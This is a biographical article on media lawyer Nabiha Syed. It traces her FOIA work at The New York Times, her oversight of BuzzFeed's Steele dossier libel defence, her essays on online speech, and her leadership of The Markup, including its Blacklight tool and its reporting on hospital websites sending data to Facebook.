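# Nabiha Syed: media lawyer, chief executive of The Markup and head of the Mozilla Foundation

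## How did Nabiha Syed become a media lawyer?

Nabiha Syed is an American lawyer who has led the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser, since July 2024. She started in 2011 with a one-year fellowship in the legal department of The New York Times, then spent three years at the media law firm Levine Sullivan Koch & Schulz. From 2015 to 2019 she was a lawyer at BuzzFeed, the online news and entertainment company, and until 2024 she ran The Markup, a newsroom that investigates how powerful institutions use technology. Most of these dates come from her own résumé, in *Nabiha Syed* by DirectWomen, an organisation that prepares women lawyers for corporate boards.

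### What a media lawyer does

Media lawyers do much of their work before a story is published. They read drafts, ask what evidence supports each damaging claim, and suggest changes or cuts. The main danger is libel, a published false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation and for which that person can sue. American publishers have unusual protection because the US Constitution's First Amendment protects speech and the press from government restriction. Since 1964 the Supreme Court has required public officials who sue for libel to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, so checking a story carefully before publication also helps the publisher defend it in court.

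Newsgathering law applies at an earlier stage and governs how reporters may obtain information, including through leaks, recordings and protected sources. A lawyer in this field might advise on whether to use a stolen document or fight a subpoena that would expose a source. Access litigation means suing to open government records or proceedings to the press and public. NPR advertised a fellowship for recent law graduates, similar to the one Syed held at the Times. The fellow would draft records requests, appeal refusals and help with the lawsuits that follow, along with some pre-publication review.

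The legal ground for an access suit depends on what the reporter wants to see. The First Amendment gives the public a right to attend criminal trials, as the Supreme Court held in 1980, but no general right to read government files. Reporters seeking files rely on statutes, above all the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which requires agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. Syed's early work involved both kinds of suit.

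### Yale, Oxford and a clinic that students founded

Syed earned a bachelor's degree from Johns Hopkins University in 2007 and a law degree from Yale in 2010. She then went to Balliol College, Oxford, on a Marshall Scholarship, which pays for American graduates to study in Britain, and finished a master's degree in comparative media law and policy in 2011. There she compared approaches to libel, copyright and freedom of information, according to *Nabiha Syed*, a profile from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, where she was a non-residential fellow.

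In a 2024 essay on her move to Mozilla, Syed wrote that she went into media law to defend people whose work "helped us see one another". She wrote this well over a decade later, to introduce herself to Mozilla's supporters, so her choices at law school are better evidence of her interest in the field. The main one was the Media Freedom and Information Access clinic.

A law school clinic is a course in which students work on real cases under supervision. Four Yale students, including Syed and Margot Kaminski, founded this one in 2009, at first under the name "practicum". Kaminski, later a law professor at the University of Colorado, also lists herself as a co-founder on her CV. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Nabiha Syed* calls the clinic the first of its kind in the country, though this is a line in a short biography of one of its founders.

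When the clinic was about a year old, Rachael Scarborough King interviewed Syed and the supervising professor, Jack Balkin, for the Columbia Journalism Review. Ten students were then working without charge on national security, online speech and access to state and federal records. They had represented more than a dozen clients. Newsrooms had less money for lawyers than before, and Syed told King, "People have a need for bodies, and we have them and we're free." Even the Times was sending the students work, which surprised her.

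Balkin saw the clinic as part of a larger shift in which outside groups were taking over jobs that twentieth-century newspapers did themselves. He argued that a nonprofit might do some of them better, because it could take on slow, expensive records cases that a newspaper would treat as secondary. Syed was more cautious. She hoped clinics would help people who had no other option or could not afford one, without replacing the newsroom lawyer who knows the reporters personally. A few years later she took that kind of newsroom job at BuzzFeed.

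A typical case begins when a reporter asks for records and doesn't get them. Yale Alumni Magazine's *Law clinic sues Obama over secret trade negotiations* describes one from after Syed's time at the clinic. In March, William New of the website Intellectual Property Watch asked the US Trade Representative for documents on trade negotiations, and by December he was suing with the students' help. The outcomes of the clinic's first cases are harder to establish. Stanford CIS credits Syed with having "successfully briefed and argued several open records cases" as the clinic's director, but gives no case names, courts or dates.

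The clinic won a well-documented victory a decade later. In December 2018 it sued the Department of Health and Human Services and related agencies over unreported clinical trial data, some of it going back ten years. Students helped argue the case, and a federal judge ordered the data released, Yale Daily News (2020) reported. By then the clinic had a full-time, foundation-supported codirector, the First Amendment lawyer David Schulz, whose appointment Yale Alumni Magazine's *School Notes* (2015) announced. Schulz was also a name partner at the firm where Syed had worked from 2012 to 2015.

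### A year at The New York Times

Syed was the Times's First Amendment Fellow in 2011 and 2012, a post the paper gives to a young lawyer each year. The fellows help David McCraw, a senior lawyer at the paper, with its Freedom of Information Act lawsuits. Charlie Savage, the reporter who has brought many of those suits, says the act "rarely works unless you file a lawsuit". He names Syed among the fellows on a page where he tracks the litigation.

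One suit concerned Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let investigators demand business records and other "tangible things" in certain national security investigations. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall had said publicly that the executive branch was misleading Congress and the public about how it interpreted the section. In October 2011 the Times and Savage sued for a classified report on the subject that the attorney general and the director of national intelligence had sent to Congress.

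The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *The New York Times v. United States Department of Justice* sets out the paper's arguments. Its lawyers wanted the judge to review the classification afresh and to treat the possibility of "secret law" as a reason for suspicion. At the least, they argued, he should read the report privately and release the parts that interpreted the statute. Judge William Pauley read it privately, but on 17 May 2012 he ruled for the government on every point and found that no part of the report could safely be released on its own. The public learned what the dispute had been about roughly a year later, when The Guardian published a secret court order under Section 215 for the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, leaked by Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor.

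Syed's visible contribution to the Section 215 case is a declaration, a signed statement of facts for the court, which McCraw filed with the paper's motion on 26 March 2012. The opinion that ended the case, *New York Times Co. v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (2012) from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, lists McCraw as the paper's only lawyer.

### The targeted-killing memo

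The second national security suit lasted more than four years and ended better for the Times than the first. Syed's work on it is also better documented.

In June 2010 the Times reporter Scott Shane asked the Justice Department for every legal opinion since 2001 on the killing of people with suspected ties to Al-Qaeda. The opinions came from the Office of Legal Counsel, which tells the executive branch what the law allows. In October 2011 Savage made a narrower request, for the memos on when the government could lawfully target a citizen. Days earlier, a US strike in Yemen had killed Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen whom the government described as an Al-Qaeda operative.

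The office refused both requests on 27 October 2011 under three FOIA exemptions. Exemption 1 covers properly classified information, Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects, and Exemption 5 covers privileged communications inside the government, including legal advice. The office would neither confirm nor deny that any records existed for Savage's request or for the part of Shane's that went beyond the Defense Department, which is known as a Glomar response. The Times appealed within the Justice Department in November, heard nothing within the twenty days FOIA allows, and sued on 20 December.

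While the case was pending, Attorney General Eric Holder and the White House adviser John Brennan gave speeches defending the programme's legality. In April 2012 the government asked Judge Colleen McMahon for ten more days to file its motion, and she agreed with some irritation. She wrote on the letter that if an official could give speeches on the matter without creating a security problem, so could any agency involved. The exchange is in the docket accompanying the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *New York Times Co. v. United States Department of Justice*. The government then conceded that one classified legal opinion matching the reporters' requests existed, but still refused to release it.

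McMahon ruled for the government in January 2013, apart from a minor question about two unclassified memos. She found no sign that officials had broken the rules when they classified the documents, and so no violation of FOIA. McMahon (2013) was plainly unhappy with this result, writing that the law had left her in "a veritable Catch-22" because it let the executive declare its actions lawful while keeping its reasons secret.

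The federal appeals court in New York reversed the central part of that ruling on 21 April 2014. It held that the government had given up its right to keep the legal analysis secret, because senior officials had assured the public that the killings were lawful and the government had published its own detailed analysis. EPIC's *Amicus Briefs* quotes the holding. The court ordered the government to release a redacted version of the 2010 memo. In 2015 it let the government keep other documents secret, and in 2016 the Justice Department agreed to pay the plaintiffs $100,000 in fees and costs, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

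Syed again contributed a declaration, which McCraw filed with the paper's own motion on 18 July 2012. In the ACLU's *Joint Appendix* (2013), the collection of documents for the appeal, it takes up three pages and has twelve exhibits, including the two refusal letters, the paper's appeals, press reports about the secret memo, and transcripts of two congressional hearings. McMahon relied on the declaration for two facts: the Times had appealed inside the department, and the department had missed its deadline. These facts mattered because FOIA requires a requester to appeal within the agency before suing, but allows the requester to sue if the agency misses its deadline.

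The declaration is unlikely to explain the eventual victory. The Holder and Brennan speeches entered the record through the government's own filings, and Syed had left by the time of the appeal, when McCraw and Stephen Gikow, the next year's fellow, represented the Times. Syed may well have drafted parts of the 2012 brief, as junior lawyers often do, but McCraw filed it.

Syed's DirectWomen résumé is the only source for other work from that year. In it, she says she supported a freedom of information suit involving confidential sources of the New York Police Department and checked Pulitzer Prize-winning investigations for libel. She doesn't identify the police case or the articles.

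### Snowden and Guantanamo

At Levine Sullivan Koch & Schulz, from 2012 to 2015, Syed handled libel, intellectual property and newsgathering cases, with a focus on new technology. According to her résumé, she represented The Guardian "as part of the Edward Snowden defense"; her client was the newspaper, not Snowden. The newspaper's legal position was uncertain because the Supreme Court had protected publishers who received illegally obtained material of public concern if they had no part in obtaining it, but the Espionage Act, the 1917 law on national defence secrets, has no exception for journalists.

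The US government never took The Guardian to court over the stories, so there are no court records like those in the Times cases, and a lawyer's advice normally stays confidential. Her résumé appears to be the only public source for her role, which could have ranged from writing a few research memos to regularly advising on what to publish.

The public record of the Guantanamo case is large, but Syed is hard to find in it. The US military was trying five men there over the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the government wanted to keep classified information out of public view, including anything the defendants said about their treatment in CIA custody. In May 2012 a group of news organisations objected, arguing that the First Amendment right to attend criminal trials also applies to military tribunals.

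They were asking the tribunal to apply a strict test. A later filing, *Press Movants' Motion to Unseal 30 October 2015 Transcript of Public Proceedings* (2016), states it most clearly. Before closing any part of a proceeding, the judge must find that there is a substantial probability of harm to a compelling interest, that no alternative to closure would protect that interest, that closure would protect it, and that the closure goes no further than necessary. Under this test, a "classified" stamp is not enough by itself to justify closure, as the government's own lawyers accepted at a hearing in October 2012.

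The courtroom stayed closed even after the principle was won. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had brought a parallel challenge, and its *Challenge to Censorship of Torture Testimony at Guantánamo Military Commission Trial* reports that the tribunal granted the government's request and that the ACLU's appeal failed. Syed's firm took the news organisations' case to the military review court in a *Petition for a Writ of Mandamus*. The lawyers on that filing were Schulz, Strom and Atcherley, who also signed the *Press Petitioners' Reply Brief* in March 2013.

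In her DirectWomen résumé, Syed says that she visited Guantanamo for the New York City Bar Association, and describes the work as "arguing for the First Amendment right of access" to the tribunals. She later called the visit "a quick trip". The association had observer status there and regularly sent members to watch and report, according to *Observing Trials at Guantanamo* (New York Law Journal, 2016), which two of them wrote, so she probably uses "arguing" to mean advocating through the association rather than addressing the tribunal.

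### Early writing on drones and tracking

Syed's articles from these years are easier to attribute because they carry her name. In 2011 she and three co-authors published *When Machines Are Watching* in the Yale Law Journal's online edition. They argued that police who track people by GPS without a warrant violate the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. In January 2012 the Supreme Court held that attaching a GPS tracker to a suspect's car is a search, though it did not decide whether police always need a warrant.

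She then turned to how new devices affected reporters. During her Times fellowship, she interviewed Mickey Osterreicher, general counsel of the National Press Photographers Association, for the Harvard Law and Policy Review. *Drones, Privacy and the Future of Photojournalism* (Syed, 2012) deals partly with how phones let anyone record the police and upload the footage. Many more people were now doing the work of photojournalists, but freelancers and bloggers often had no lawyer to call when an officer tried to stop them. The Yale clinic had set out to meet a similar need.

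Syed also co-founded DroneU.org, a website on the legal, political and social issues that drones raise. In June 2014 she and M. Berry published *Journo-Drones*, a survey of the law on drones in journalism, in the journal Communications Lawyer. By then Forbes had called her "one of the best emerging free speech lawyers", a phrase that the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Nabiha Syed* and several other biographies repeat. She had left Oxford about three years earlier, and her publicly verifiable courtroom work still consisted mainly of two declarations in other lawyers' cases.

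## What did she do at BuzzFeed, and what did she argue about online speech?

BuzzFeed hired Syed in 2015 as its first newsroom lawyer, according to the Reporters Committee. The company was known for quizzes and lists, but its news division was taking on legally risky investigations. She advised reporters before publication and managed the lawsuits that followed. By October 2017 she was an assistant general counsel, and by November 2018 she was a vice president and associate general counsel.

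In an OZY profile excerpted in Stanford CIS's *The Lawyer Protecting Your First Amendment Rights*, reporter Katie Baker recalls turning to Syed over a federal civil rights case that accused a Yale professor of sexual misconduct. Baker saw Syed's job as helping reporters expose injustice without accidentally hurting themselves, their sources or the company. Syed's department also requested records for reporters. Melissa Segura spent three years piecing together court files and other documents and noticed that one police officer had taken part in a remarkable number of arrests, some of which seemed to put him in several places at once.

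Syed says in her DirectWomen résumé that she directed the defence of more than four dozen commercial, copyright, libel and newsgathering suits. According to a Social Science Research Council biography, BuzzFeed defeated more than a dozen libel suits under her leadership. The two figures are compatible, since the first includes other kinds of suits, but neither source lists the cases.

She also mentions a secondment to BuzzFeed's data science team, where she built an internal ethics assessment for machine-learning products. This was her first known work on the ethics of automated systems. She doesn't say when the secondment took place, which products she assessed, or whether BuzzFeed changed or dropped any of them as a result.

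### What BuzzFeed published

Fusion GPS, a private research firm, investigated Donald Trump for a Republican client and later for a law firm working for the Democratic National Committee. It hired Christopher Steele, a former British official, who wrote seventeen memos in 2016 on Trump's alleged ties to Russia. The memos, known as the Steele dossier, reached the FBI and several officials and journalists.

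The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Order on Motion for Summary Judgment* (2018) gives the fullest account of how BuzzFeed got them. On 29 December 2016 the reporter Ken Bensinger met David Kramer, a former State Department official whom Senator John McCain had sent to see Steele, and left with copies of all seventeen. BuzzFeed's reporters started checking some of the claims. On 10 January 2017 CNN reported that intelligence chiefs had briefed President Obama and President-elect Trump on the allegations and that the FBI was investigating them. Bensinger and the editor-in-chief, Ben Smith, decided to publish the full 35 pages that day. Their article warned that the allegations were unverified, perhaps unverifiable, and that the document contained "some clear errors".

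Five people named in the dossier sued. Aleksej Gubarev, a technology businessman living in Cyprus, objected to the last memo, which alleged that his companies had used botnets and pornography traffic to hack the Democratic Party's leaders. BuzzFeed had not investigated that claim or contacted him. Mikhail Fridman, Petr Aven and German Khan, the owners of Russia's Alfa Bank, objected to a memo alleging illicit cash payments to Vladimir Putin in the 1990s. Michael Cohen, Trump's personal lawyer, also sued.

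### How the fair report privilege worked

A publisher who repeats a libel is normally liable for it too, even with a warning attached, so BuzzFeed's disclaimers were not a sufficient defence. BuzzFeed relied mainly on the fair report privilege, which protects fair and accurate accounts of official proceedings even when the allegations in them are false. Its other privilege defence, "neutral reportage", would have covered neutral reporting of newsworthy accusations made outside official proceedings. Judge Ursula Ungaro had already rejected that defence because she had decided that New York law governed the defences in Gubarev's case, and New York doesn't recognise it.

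New York's courts read "official proceeding" broadly enough to include a confidential investigation. BuzzFeed could show that intelligence chiefs had briefed both presidents on the dossier, that the FBI had assessed its credibility, and that the Justice Department had used it in applications to wiretap Carter Page, a Trump adviser. Steele wrote the last memo, which contained the allegations about Gubarev, on 13 December 2016, four days after McCain gave the earlier sixteen to the FBI's director. The FBI had obtained the last memo before BuzzFeed published, but nothing in the record showed that any official had acted on those allegations.

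Ungaro ruled for BuzzFeed anyway on 19 December 2018. The same memo discussed Page and the Trump campaign's alleged cooperation with Russia, both of which the FBI was investigating, and she extended the privilege from those passages to the rest of the memo. She reasoned that a line-by-line test would force a news organisation to find out which sentences of a document the government was secretly examining before it could publish any of them. Gubarev's lawyers cited cases that had used such a test, but she found those cases different because their defendants had summarised or embellished a proceeding, whereas BuzzFeed "simply published" the document. For the same reason she found the article "fair and true".

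The law also requires that an ordinary reader be able to tell the article concerns an official proceeding. Ungaro thought BuzzFeed's own text did not make this clear enough, but the words "CNN reported" linked to a story that described the briefings and the FBI's inquiry. She followed a 2017 Nevada Supreme Court decision and held that a conspicuous link was enough. She rejected Gubarev's objection that the link was blue but not underlined.

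Ungaro decided the case on the privilege. On the same day, she ruled that Gubarev was a private figure, so he would not have had to meet the higher standard of fault that applies to public officials. Gubarev's lawyer, Val Gurvits, correctly told iMediaEthics that the judge had ruled on "a narrow legal issue" and that nothing in the decision suggested the allegations were true.

### How the suits ended

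Cohen was the first to give up, withdrawing in April 2018 after suing that January. No court had ruled on his claims, and federal prosecutors were investigating his finances. Bloomberg's *Trump Lawyer Cohen Drops Suits Against BuzzFeed, Fusion GPS* notes that withdrawing spared him from answering detailed questions in the litigation.

Gubarev appealed to the federal appeals court in Atlanta, where the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press and 32 media organisations filed a brief supporting BuzzFeed. He dropped the appeal in November 2021. emptywheel's *Aleksej Gubarev Drops Lawsuit After DOJ Confirms Steele Dossier Report Naming Gubarev's* (2021) reproduces a joint statement in which he accepted the ruling that BuzzFeed had a right to publish. The appeals court therefore never decided whether a privilege defence can rely this heavily on a hyperlink.

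The Alfa Bank owners' suit lasted longer. They sued in May 2017 in New York Supreme Court, the state's trial court, and a state appeals court upheld BuzzFeed's use of the privilege in May 2019. The trial court then dismissed the suit in *Fridman v Buzzfeed, Inc* (2021). Justice Francis Kahn went further than Ungaro in two ways. He held that BuzzFeed's article, which said McCain had given the memos to the FBI's director, was enough to alert readers even without the links. He also thought the owners would lose even without the privilege, because they could not prove that BuzzFeed had knowingly or recklessly published a falsehood.

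The owners dropped their New York appeals in March 2022, just after Western governments imposed sanctions over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to *Russian oligarchs drop suit against investigative firm Fusion GPS*. They also dropped a separate suit against Fusion GPS the same day.

### Syed's part in the defence

Syed directed the defence from inside the company, and outside lawyers conducted it in court. Davis Wright Tremaine (2018), a law firm with a large media practice, credited the Florida victory to its own team. Nathan Siegel of the same firm represented BuzzFeed in the 2019 New York appeal. An in-house lawyer typically chooses the firm, approves the strategy and budget, gathers evidence from colleagues and advises on whether to settle. The Knight First Amendment Institute accurately says that Syed "oversaw" the litigation. She left BuzzFeed well before Kahn's ruling in 2021.

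Her role before publication is less clear. When Nicco Mele introduced her at Harvard in 2018, he gave the dossier as an example of leaked material she had advised on publishing. Her advice is confidential, and the Florida court attributes the decision to publish to Smith and Bensinger.

### Was publication defensible?

The legal victory did not settle whether publishing the dossier was ethical. Tobitt (2018) reported in *Buzzfeed News wins lawsuit against Russian businessman named in unverified 'dirty dossier'* that BuzzFeed had "faced intense media criticism". Newsrooms are normally expected to check accusations before publishing them. Readers could not check the dossier's accusations themselves, and the people accused had to answer claims whose sources they couldn't see.

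BuzzFeed replied that the dossier mattered whether or not it was true. Officials had briefed two presidents on it, and the public could not judge that episode from CNN's description alone. Matt Mittenthal, a BuzzFeed spokesman, told iMediaEthics that both parties agreed the dossier was an important part of the government's investigation. ClickOrlando's *Oligarchs drop defamation lawsuit over Trump-Russia dossier* (2022), an Associated Press story, calls the dossier "largely discredited". That later loss of credibility doesn't defeat BuzzFeed's argument, and publication also made it easier for outsiders to find the errors.

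The argument is much weaker for Gubarev's name. Readers could have understood what the presidents had heard without it, and BuzzFeed removed one source's identifying details within about three hours of publication, so it clearly could have redacted his name too. It did so in February 2017, after he sued. Courthouse News reports that BuzzFeed also apologised to him while standing by its decision to publish.

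### Two other cases

In 2015 BuzzFeed published "The King of Bullsh*t News", an investigation into Michael Leidig and his agency, Central European News, which sold strange stories from around the world to British tabloids. BuzzFeed alleged that many of the stories were inaccurate or invented. Leidig and the agency sued for libel in New York. In March 2019 a federal judge dismissed the case because they had not produced evidence that BuzzFeed's claims were false, and an appeals court agreed that December. The case is better evidence than the dossier of how well BuzzFeed's reporting stood up, because here BuzzFeed had made the accusations itself.

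In her 2018 Salant Lecture at Harvard, Syed said that a month earlier she had argued for BuzzFeed in New York Supreme Court that the First Amendment gives a right of access to the New York Police Department's disciplinary records. State law then kept most of these records confidential, so BuzzFeed needed a constitutional argument, and she was asking the judge to extend that right well beyond the courts. She called her strategy "access federalism", meaning that lawyers should try such arguments in state courts while the federal courts were changing. Her résumé lists the case but not its result. New York repealed the confidentiality law in June 2020.

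### "Real Talk About Fake News"

Syed also wrote about social media companies while defending BuzzFeed. Around 2015 or 2016, she and Smith published a piece calling for platforms to explain how they moderate and promote content. She made a fuller argument in *Real Talk About Fake News* (Syed, 2017), published in the Yale Law Journal's online forum that October. She asks why deliberately false information now spreads so fast and persuades so well. She thinks the theories that American lawyers use to explain free speech can't answer this, even though those theories shaped the platforms' rules.

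She mainly criticizes the "marketplace of ideas", the view that truth tends to win when ideas compete freely, so the remedy for a false statement is more speech. This view assumes that competing ideas meet, but online, people can easily avoid views they dislike, and there is so much material that many ideas never get a hearing. She argues that the theory also does little to account for power, because it dates from a time when only a few speakers could reach a mass audience. She gives the example of Saudi "cyber troops" who used more speech as a weapon, burying critical Twitter posts under unrelated messages and hashtags without stopping the critics from speaking.

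She considers two alternatives, autonomy theories and collectivist theories. Under autonomy theories, speech is valuable as an exercise of personal freedom, so a false story may not be a problem. Under collectivist theories, the test is whether citizens receive what they need to govern themselves. Syed likes the collectivist emphasis on listeners, but these theories focus on politics and leave out most of what people do online. In practice, the platforms had borrowed from all three theories without choosing one, so users could not predict the rules. Leaked Facebook guidelines, for instance, protected white men from hate speech but not black children.

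Syed then describes five features of online speech that she says these theories overlook:

- **Filters.** Search terms and algorithms choose what each person sees. Someone who clicks on a false story about a candidate's health will get more of them, and recommendations can drift towards the extreme.
- **Communities.** People find others who share their beliefs regardless of distance, and trust one another over television anchors or newspapers.
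- **Amplification.** A rumour grows on message boards until larger outlets treat the volume of discussion as news. Her example is the conspiracy theory about the murder of Seth Rich, a Democratic Party employee, which moved from forums to prominent Twitter accounts and then to Fox News.
- **Speed.** Easy sharing lets propagandists test many versions of a message and keep the ones that work. Corrections travel more slowly, partly because people who want to believe a story have little interest in its debunking.
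- **Profit.** Advertising pays by the click, and an invented story costs almost nothing to produce.

These features help explain the steps the companies were already taking. Google was adjusting its search results, Facebook was demoting links from suspected spammers, and both had barred fake news sites from their advertising programmes. Syed points out that cutting off advertising money does nothing about propaganda made for other reasons.

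She opposes leaving the problem to the platforms, since little besides public outcry would stop them from abusing the power to censor. She also rejects a hands-off approach. She proposes developing a new theory from the "democratic culture" idea of Jack Balkin, her clinic supervisor at Yale. Balkin's idea is that everyone should be able to take a meaningful part in making and spreading culture. The new theory would draw on psychology and sociology as well as law, require far more information from the companies, and help the public hold their automated systems to account.

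Syed explains the problem better than she solves it. She describes what a theory of online speech should take into account but gives no rule for deciding which posts a platform should remove, or who should decide. A defender of the marketplace of ideas could also treat several of the features she identifies as market failures and keep the basic model. Some First Amendment scholars did keep it, arguing that falsehood will always exist and that the better response is to make real news more appealing.

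Some of her evidence is also weaker than the essay suggests. In a footnote she cites Richard Fletcher and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, who found no support for the idea that online audiences are more fragmented than offline ones. This finding complicates her account of closed communities. She also writes that people will rate a familiar false headline as more accurate than an unfamiliar true one, but the study she cites, by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues, mainly showed that people find a false headline more believable if they have seen it before.

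Syed had tried to narrow the term "fake news" to deliberate falsehoods spread at scale, but politicians kept using it for coverage they disliked. *How We Talk About the Press* (2020) describes how it had become a "rhetorical bludgeon" against journalists. Techdirt (2018), a technology policy site, called her earlier essay "thorough and insightful" and had her on its podcast.

### "Guides, Not Gatekeepers"

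In her Salant Lecture at Harvard's Shorenstein Center on 14 November 2018, Syed turned from platforms to journalists. She began with Ida B. Wells, who investigated lynching in the 1890s with $500 raised from black women's clubs and lost her newspaper office to a mob. Syed contrasted Wells with the mass media of the 1960s and 1970s, above all CBS, which had money and huge audiences and decided what the public would hear. The Supreme Court came to accept that role, but it treated each medium differently. In 1969 it let the government require broadcasters to air contrasting views, and in 1974 it protected newspapers' editorial judgement.

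She argued that journalists had lost that position, but many still behaved as if they held it. Her example was the caravan of Central American migrants that dominated the news before the 2018 midterm elections. A conspiracy theory about who was paying for it spread from message boards to Fox News, and mainstream outlets then repeated it to debunk it. This is the amplification process she described in her essay, with journalists carrying out the last step.

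She wanted reporters to act instead as guides who understand how information moves online, openly defend democratic norms, earn trust by publishing documents and data, and treat the audience as participants. She borrowed the novelist Arundhati Roy's image of a pile of waste in the middle of a room. A gatekeeper would ask when it arrived and collect two opinions, while a guide would ask what went wrong with the sewer. Her model was work by two BuzzFeed journalists, Megha Rajagopalan and Lam Vo, who documented how politicians in Myanmar used Facebook to spread propaganda against the Rohingya. Guides would also need support that big institutions once provided, so she proposed legal aid for journalists in every state, affordable libel insurance and new ways to distribute their work.

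In the lecture, Syed criticised "journalism by stenography", which presents facts with little context. But five weeks later BuzzFeed won the dossier case in Florida largely because it had reproduced a document without adding to it. Under the fair report privilege, a guide who explains and judges an official document takes on more legal risk than a gatekeeper who merely passes it along.

Martha Minow, a former dean of Harvard Law School, asked how one would tell Syed's guides from those of Fox News. Syed agreed that Fox already had guides and had nearly mastered the method. She said hers would differ in their commitment to democratic norms and their good faith about facts, but admitted that she had no good language for identifying bad faith. She also didn't want the law to decide who counts as a journalist. When Minow asked whether an audience for such work existed, Syed said, "I don't know,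 but I've got to believe that there is."

### Teaching and honours

Syed held several academic posts alongside her BuzzFeed job. In October 2017 she was a visiting fellow at Yale Law School and a non-resident fellow at Stanford, and by November 2018 she had taught media law to journalism students at Columbia as an adjunct. She was also vice chair of the Student Press Law Center, which gives legal help to student reporters.

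The New York Law Journal named her a "Rising Star" in 2016, and the International Bar Association made her a finalist for its young lawyer award in 2017, according to Data & Society (2018). Her résumé dates her award from the Reporters Committee to 2016, but other biographies give 2018. The later date is more likely, because the Data & Society biography, written for a talk in February 2018, lists the other two honours but not this one.

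## What did she do as head of The Markup?

Syed took over The Markup after its founders had fallen out and most of its journalists had resigned. Julia Angwin and Jeff Larson had investigated algorithms together at ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, and in 2018 they set out to build a publication devoted to such work. It would collect its own data on how technology affects people instead of relying on what companies disclosed. Sue Gardner, a former head of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, joined as co-founder and chief executive. Craig Newmark, founder of the classified advertising site Craigslist, gave $20 million.

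### The founders' dispute

Gardner fired Angwin by email on 22 April 2019, about three months before the planned launch. Five of the seven editorial staff quit in protest.

Angwin had already appealed to Newmark in a letter, which the Columbia Journalism Review printed in full in *The Markup ousts editor in chief Julia Angwin, prompting resignations* (2019). She wrote that Gardner wanted a "cause" rather than a "publication", rated job candidates by how negative they were about technology companies, and had urged her to run headlines such as "Facebook is a dumpster fire". She also said that Gardner had asked her in March to give up the editorship and become a columnist.

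Axios' *Behind-the-scenes turmoil at Big Tech watchdog site The Markup* (2019) reported that Gardner and Larson denied the mission had changed. They blamed Angwin's management. In CJR's *Here's what happened inside The Markup* (2019), Gardner said that Angwin travelled too much, resisted performance reviews and had hired only three of seven planned employees by December. Angwin replied that she had never refused reviews and that promoting The Markup at conferences was part of her job. One of the journalists who quit said Larson's description of Angwin did not match the staff's experience.

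The two sides agreed on more of the facts than their statements suggest. Gardner showed CJR the spreadsheet of candidates, which recorded their attitudes to the industry along with their experience and other criteria. She said she was looking for scepticism because much technology reporting repeated press releases, and that the headline came up in a wider discussion about being direct.

The funders said they would reassess their support. On 24 May, Newmark announced that Gardner and Larson were no longer with The Markup (Roush, 2019, *Angwin in talks to return to The Markup*). Their departure settled who would run the newsroom, but it remained unclear whose account was more accurate.

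### From president to chief executive

The Markup (2019) announced on 6 August that Angwin was returning as editor-in-chief and that Syed was joining as president. Each would report directly to a new independent board, so neither supervised the other.

Syed's DirectWomen résumé gives a slightly different account, in which The Markup's "primary investor" promoted her from general counsel after the founders' "implosion" and she launched the company six months after joining. The six months fit, but the August announcement describes her as coming straight from BuzzFeed and mentions no earlier post at The Markup.

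The résumé also lists her as chief executive from 2020. The Markup (2020) still called her president on 19 February, six days before the launch, and The Markup (2022) called her "President and CEO" that April. So she became chief executive between those dates, and probably launched the newsroom as president.

### A newsroom that didn't track its readers

The Markup began publishing on 25 February 2020 with a newsroom of 19. It promised readers it would not expose them to third-party tracking or sell their information. Keeping the promise was harder than the staff expected. They rejected eight email services before a small Dutch company agreed to build them a newsletter without tracking, as Nieman Lab's *Big tech is watching you. Who's watching big tech?* (2020) recounts.

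The policy ruled out most digital advertising, which left The Markup dependent on donors. It also prevented Syed from seeing which stories people read or whether they opened the newsletter. In her Harvard lecture she had urged journalists to treat the audience as participants, and now she had to do this without the usual data. She told Nieman Lab that she was asking marketing professors how publications had engaged their audiences in 1985.

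### The Markup Method

Reporters built a dataset to test a question, often through records requests or scraping, which means using software to collect information from websites. They then asked outside experts to look for mistakes and gave the subject of the investigation the data and code before publication. They published as much of the material as they safely could, with a detailed account of the analysis.

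The Markup's first big story, produced with Consumer Reports, examined how the insurer Allstate proposed to adjust car insurance prices in Maryland. The reporters found that its supposedly complex algorithm produced a "suckers list" of big spenders who would pay larger increases than other customers. They had sent Allstate their data and code the previous November. The company declined to answer detailed questions and raised no specific objection to the statistics.

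This procedure also makes a libel suit easier to defend, as a lawyer's checks before publication do. The approach came largely from Angwin, who told Nieman Lab that science had inspired it, and it built on her earlier work with Larson.

### Blacklight

In September 2020, The Markup released Blacklight, a tool that lets anyone check a website for tracking without creating an account or installing anything. The user types in an address, and Blacklight opens the site in an automated browser, as a new visitor would. It then reports how many advertising trackers and third-party cookies the site loads, whether the site records keystrokes or mouse movements, and whether it sends information about the visit to Facebook or Google.

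Surya Mattu, a data journalist on the original team, built it. Syed's DirectWomen résumé lists 13 million users for it. That figure is hard to check because a newsroom that avoids tracking people can count scans more easily than individuals, and one person may run many scans.

Blacklight also can't log in to private accounts, so the newsroom needed volunteers to find out what happened inside a hospital's patient portal.

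### What hospitals sent to Facebook

The Meta Pixel is code from Facebook's parent company that website owners install to measure and target their advertising. It records the pages people visit, the buttons they click and some of what they type. In 2022 Todd Feathers, Simon Fondrie-Teitler, Angie Waller and Mattu tested the websites of Newsweek's top 100 American hospitals by clicking the buttons for booking an appointment and recording what the browser sent to Facebook.

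On 33 of the sites, the click sent Facebook a packet of data tied to the user's IP address, a number that can usually be linked to a person or household. The Markup's *Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (2022) reports that the packet from University Hospitals Cleveland Medical Center contained the doctor's name and the search term the reporters had used to find her, "pregnancy termination". A Scripps Memorial booking page also sent the name, email address and phone number entered in the form. The pixel had scrambled these details, but Meta uses the scrambled versions to match people to Facebook profiles, and the reporters unscrambled most of them with a free online tool.

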